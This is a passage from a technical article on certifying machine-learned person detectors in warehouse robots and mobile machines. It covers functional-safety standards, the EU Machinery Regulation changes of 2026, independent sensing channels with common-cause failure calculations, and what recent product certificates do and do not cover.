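which is in the range for PL d. This calculation covers random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks or a chip that burns out. Copies of a part fail at different times, so data from many copies give a rate, and a spare channel helps because both are unlikely to fail together.

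A wrong formula for stopping distance is a different kind of fault, which the standards call systematic. It is in every vehicle from the first day and causes a failure whenever the conditions for it arise. The standards control such faults through the development process. They require written specifications, reviews, prescribed tests and records, and these requirements become stricter at higher levels. When assessors accept ordinary software for SIL 2, they usually base that decision on how the team developed it. They do not measure its hourly failure rate.

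### Why a network's misses fit neither category

A detector with fixed weights gives essentially the same output each time it receives the same image, and every vehicle in the fleet has the same weaknesses. Its misses are therefore systematic failures rather than random hardware faults. Running a second copy of the network on a spare computer would protect against a failed chip, but both copies would miss the same person. Built-in checks can detect a broken wire, but they can't detect a miss because the detector's output is the same as it would be for an empty aisle.

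The misses resemble systematic faults more closely, but the usual remedy of finding and removing mistakes before release does not work on them. If a detector finds 98% of people, the other 2% may be the normal result of careful training, and no reviewer could trace them to a line of code. Even with a perfect development record, the team would still need to know how often the detector misses someone, and failure data on the electronics do not include that rate. Kurzidem and colleagues had to translate PL b into a target for missed people themselves.

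Road vehicle engineers have a separate category for such errors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers random and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 adds "functional insufficiencies" for systems with complex sensors such as cameras and lidar. A system has a functional insufficiency when it works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a detector misses someone in unusual clothing.

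Simple sensors have insufficiencies too. A working laser scanner can miss a person lying below its beam, and the failure rate of its electronics does not include that case. IEC 61496, the standard for sensors that protect people, therefore also specifies what a sensor must be able to detect. A certified sensor's failures per hour cannot be compared directly with a network's misses per encounter, because the two rates measure different things.

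### What current documents require

These documents cover different industries and have different legal weight:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it provides for a trained component |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, any industry | Published in January 2024 as guidance | Risk factors, methods and possible architectures |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, any industry | In development | Requirements to use alongside functional safety standards |
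| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Published | A safety argument, AI safety requirements, and rules for data and models |
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published | Safety requirements for the robot, with general standards such as ISO 13849 for its control system |
| EASA guidance, aviation | Concept paper of 2024 | Objectives for data and learning, for systems that assist or work with a person |
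| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Legal duties on control systems, with AI requirements to follow by August 2028 |

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three uses of AI. AI can be part of a safety function, control a machine that a conventional safety function guards, or help engineers develop a safety function. The testing company Nemko points out that the report contains no mandatory requirements. Manufacturers can follow its advice, but it gives certifiers no requirements to check a product against.

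TS 22440 is meant to supply that list. In the proposal for it, the British standards body BSI says that existing cross-industry functional safety standards "do not comprehensively address" AI in safety-critical systems. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's project page for Part 1, that part will contain requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures for the same three uses. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026. Makers can design with the drafts in mind, but the committee can still change them.

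ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest match to the evidence an AMLAS team produces. According to a BSI summary, it is meant to fill gaps in ISO 26262 and guide the creation of safety evidence throughout development and use. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a lifecycle that begins with a safety argument and AI safety requirements, followed by data management and model development. Engineers derive these requirements from the functions and safety requirements allocated to the AI system, its possible inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. The warehouse team could borrow all of this but would still have to show PL d under machinery standards.

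ISO 10218 is less helpful to a robot maker using a trained component. It sets requirements for industrial robots but relies on general standards such as ISO 13849 for the reliability of their safety functions, and BSI sees the gap in those general standards.

In aviation, the authorities approve a particular design, so a maker can agree with them in advance on what evidence a trained component needs. EASA's guidance sets objectives for parts of that evidence, such as the checks on data distribution and completeness for aircraft collision avoidance. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, seven articles of the civil aviation law now require rule-makers to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account in future EU aviation rules on AI safety components. This 2026 amendment leaves aviation's own approval system in place.

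### The Machinery Regulation and the 2026 changes

Under the Machinery Regulation, errors in a control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", but the wording does not make clear whether failing to detect a person counts as such an error. A maker might argue that it does not, because the software did what it was built to do. If it does count, a detector that is the only trigger for the brakes could hardly comply, because it will eventually miss someone. The maker of a vehicle with another channel that also triggers the brakes has a much better argument for compliance, since one miss then need not put anyone in danger.

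The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could be hazardous. This rule would be very hard to meet for a vehicle that kept retraining its own person detector on site.

The manufacturer must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For software-based safety systems in machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, it must keep data on safety decisions for one year. After a collision, these records could show which version was running, but a missed person might appear only as the absence of a detection.

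IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that much depends on how the law treats self-evolving systems. Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation includes safety components whose self-evolving behaviour comes from machine learning. Their makers need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised for the task. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A detector that learns during use clearly qualifies, but the term could be read to include or exclude a detector with frozen weights, which learned its behaviour from data but no longer changes.

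Whether a frozen detector counts as self-evolving may also decide which AI requirements apply later. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act so that its high-risk rules do not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale. However, a safety component counts as high-risk only if the product it belongs to requires a third-party assessment. If frozen detectors are not self-evolving, many of them could be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new requirements.

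Between January 2027 and August 2028, machine makers will work mainly with the regulation's existing text. Until equivalent standards exist for machinery, they may also use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine. An article in Social Europe calls the change concerning for workers, because AI is taking over protective tasks from mechanical safeguards and its failure can be fatal. But the law requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so whether workers lose protection will depend largely on the requirements the Commission writes.

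### Keeping the network out of the safety function

A maker can avoid most of these uncertainties if the safety function does not depend on the network. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that because engineers do not know exactly how a trained network works, they should treat it as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check or guard its behaviour during operation. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "safe use of AI" with attempts to make "safe AI", which they think provide little credible assurance.

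Their argument suits purpose-specific models because a narrow task lets engineers identify the hazards and design the guard for them. If the PL d claim rests on a simple sensor, a short program and the brakes, developers can also retrain the network every month without reassessing that claim, provided the change does not alter the speeds or situations the guard must handle.

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built such a guard for a small wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. One subsystem plans routes and drives, and a separate safety program, written as explicit rules, stops the robot if it comes too close to an obstacle. The researchers used a tool called AJPF to check every way the program could run and confirm that it meets its requirement. Another tool, Dafny, helped them verify the program's connection to the rest of the robot. They then tested the complete design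 in simulation and in a laboratory.

The requirement is that the robot stops immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A proof of the program's decisions does not cover how far the robot rolls after the stop command. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier warehouse example (0.2 seconds and 1 metre per second squared), a robot could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were moving at about 0.17 metres per second or slower. The distance has to be based on the robot's real braking performance, and the proof then shows that the program acts at that distance.

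The words "when the robot detects" are just as important, because Benjumea and colleagues exclude low-level sensor processing from their proof. In their simulation, the safety program reads the same laser scan as the navigation system. If the laser misses a glass door, the navigation system may drive the robot towards it without the safety program detecting an obstacle. Because the two programs share a sensor, a proof about either one does not remove this weakness.

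### What an independent channel saves

The benefit of a truly independent channel is large. At 20 encounters an hour, the earlier limit of one dangerous failure per million hours lets a camera detector that works alone fail in only one encounter in 20 million. Now add an ultrasonic sensor that fails to detect one person in 10,000. If its failures have nothing to do with the camera's, the detector may fail as often as

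(1 ÷ 20,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 in 2,000 encounters.

A team could support that figure with about 6,000 test encounters without a failure, instead of 60 million.

A shared cause can undo this quickly. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several channels at once. Both the camera and the ultrasonic sensor may fail to detect a person who steps out from behind a rack, or a load may slip and cover both of them. The table assumes the same two failure rates and varies the share of the sensor's failures in which a common cause also makes the camera fail:

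| Share of sensor failures with a common cause | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| 0.1% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours |
| 1% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 48,000 hours |
| 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 hours |

At 1%, the vehicle fails 21 times as often as allowed. Improving the detector would barely help, because even if the common cause were the only reason it failed, the rate would still be 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The team has to remove the common cause or improve the ultrasonic sensor.

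Showing that the channels are independent is also hard, because the team has to test the camera on about 6,000 encounters in which the ultrasonic sensor fails. The sensor fails only once in 10,000 encounters, so collecting that many failures in ordinary work would take the 60 million encounters the team hoped to avoid. The team can collect them faster by choosing postures, clothing and positions that make the sensor fail, but then it must argue that these represent the failures that occur in ordinary work.

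Two channels are less likely to fail from the same cause if they sense by different physical principles. Darkness, glare and reflective strips, for example, can defeat a camera but have no direct effect on sound. Using different principles does not protect against causes further along the chain from detection to stopping, such as worn brakes, a wet floor or a stopping distance miscalculated for both channels.

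### The case for letting a network decide

A simple sensor can detect that something is there but may not distinguish a person from an object. This matters for a vehicle that picks up pallets. The robot in the earlier example needed 2.4 metres to stop for something stationary, but 5.9 metres for a person walking towards it.

If the vehicle has to treat every object as a person who might be walking, it must slow down a lot near its loads. One metre from a pallet, it could travel at about 1.2 metres per second if the pallet were certain to stay still, but at only 0.34 metres per second if the pallet might be a person. In the last few centimetres, it must either ignore the sensor or fail to collect the pallet. Warehouse vehicles can avoid this problem by reducing the protected area near known pick-up points, but a robot that hands parts to people in changing places has no fixed points where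 that reduction could be programmed.

Developers of learned detection argue this forcefully. Algorized (2026), which is working with the robot maker KUKA, says that making a robot safer by conventional means slows the production line. It claims that its learned radar system can tell a person from a robot or an object, detect someone standing still by their breathing, and predict movement. NVIDIA, which sells computers for robots, calls AI-driven safety "the key" now that robots are starting to work outside cages, but neither company's announcement gives a miss rate.

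Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, so a guard may need AI of its own, as long as it differs from the system it checks. They also want AI-based checkers to be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". This is a demanding condition because someone still has to demonstrate the reliability of a trained network.

How the network's output affects the brakes therefore matters more than whether the robot has a network. If the network can only add stops, the simple sensor still provides its protection when the network misses a person, and the maker need not claim any reliability for the network. If the network can cancel a stop or permit a higher speed, a person it mislabels as a pallet loses that protection. The network is then performing a safety function, and at PL d it would have to meet the same target of one failure in 20 million encounters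 unless something else limits the harm. This second design is the hardest to assure, but it also has the strongest commercial case, because developers who want faster robots usually need the network to cancel stops or permit higher speeds.

### What the certificates cover

Several companies announced certified products in 2026, but their certificates cover different things:

| Product | What has a certificate or rating | Trained model |
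|---|---|---|
| Sonair ADAR One | The ultrasonic sensor, SIL 2 and PL d | Sonair describes it as independent of cameras and AI |
| Mantis MR-1 | The robot arm, with safety features at PL d | The company mentions "Physical AI" but no assessment of a trained model |
| Algorized and KUKA system | The Texas Instruments radar sensor, SIL 2 | Algorized names no certificate for its model |
| NVIDIA IGX Thor and Halos | Computer hardware, operating software and development processes | No certificate named for a person detector |

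On 30 June 2026, the Norwegian company Sonair announced what it calls the first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor (*Robotersicherheit wird dreidimensional*). The sensor covers 180 degrees in both directions, while many mobile robots rely on laser scanners that measure a single flat layer. Sonair reports fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour (Automation World, *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*). The certifier exida issued the certificate under the Machinery Directive, which the new regulation replaces in January 2027.

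The figure is a rate of faults in the sensor's electronics, not the chance of missing a person. If the vehicle checked the sensor once a day, faults at that rate would leave it failed and undetected for less than two millionths of the time on average. That is about a fiftieth of the 1 in 10,000 assumed for the sensor in the earlier example. The sensor could easily miss more people because they are outside its reach or their clothes return a weak echo than because its electronics have failed.

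A certified sensor also doesn't give the whole vehicle PL d, because the failure rates of everything in the stopping chain add up. If the safety controller contributed 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the brakes 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total would be 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, still within PL d. If the brakes contributed 8 × 10⁻⁷ instead, the total would be 1.15 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for PL d.

Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that SGS Fimko had certified its fenceless robot arm, which can move at up to 10 metres per second, under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm senses how close objects are and adjusts its speed. The company says that all the arm's safety features reach PL d. Measuring the distance to an object does not require recognising a person, so the certificate is poor evidence that an assessor has accepted learned detection.

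NVIDIA's announcement is the easiest to misread as evidence that a detector works. The company describes an isolated safety processor as "SIL 3 capable", its base software as certified to automotive standards, and its development processes as assessed by TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. These assurances are useful because a detector needs a working computer, but that computer could still run a detector that misses one person in four. The humanoid robot maker Agility is building the platform into its own human detection system, and the detector in that system needs separate evidence. NVIDIA also says that it leads the work on IEC 61508 and TS 22440, which gives it expertise in the standards and a commercial interest in what they allow.

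Established makers of safety equipment are also working on this but have not finished. B&I's *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety* reports that SICK, a large German maker of industrial sensors, is evaluating how AI and simulation could make machine safety more flexible. None of these announcements describes a certificate for a trained person detector, though a company could hold one without advertising it.

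Certifiers are also working out what evidence to accept. TÜV SÜD says there are few established procedures for making AI test results usable in a conformity assessment. It has partnered with the testing company QuantPi, whose software reports an AI system's performance with statistical confidence limits. QuantPi's chief executive says a notified body for machinery has formally recognised the company's evidence. The recognition applies to a test method, and TÜV SÜD speaks of a path towards "future certification".

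The method needs no access to the training data or the model's weights, so it is practical for a detector bought from a supplier. It can bound the failure rate in the situations tested, provided the tests match real use. It cannot show how the developers chose their images or whether the requirements include every hazard, so a certifier that wants evidence that systematic faults are controlled will also have to ask the supplier for records on both points.
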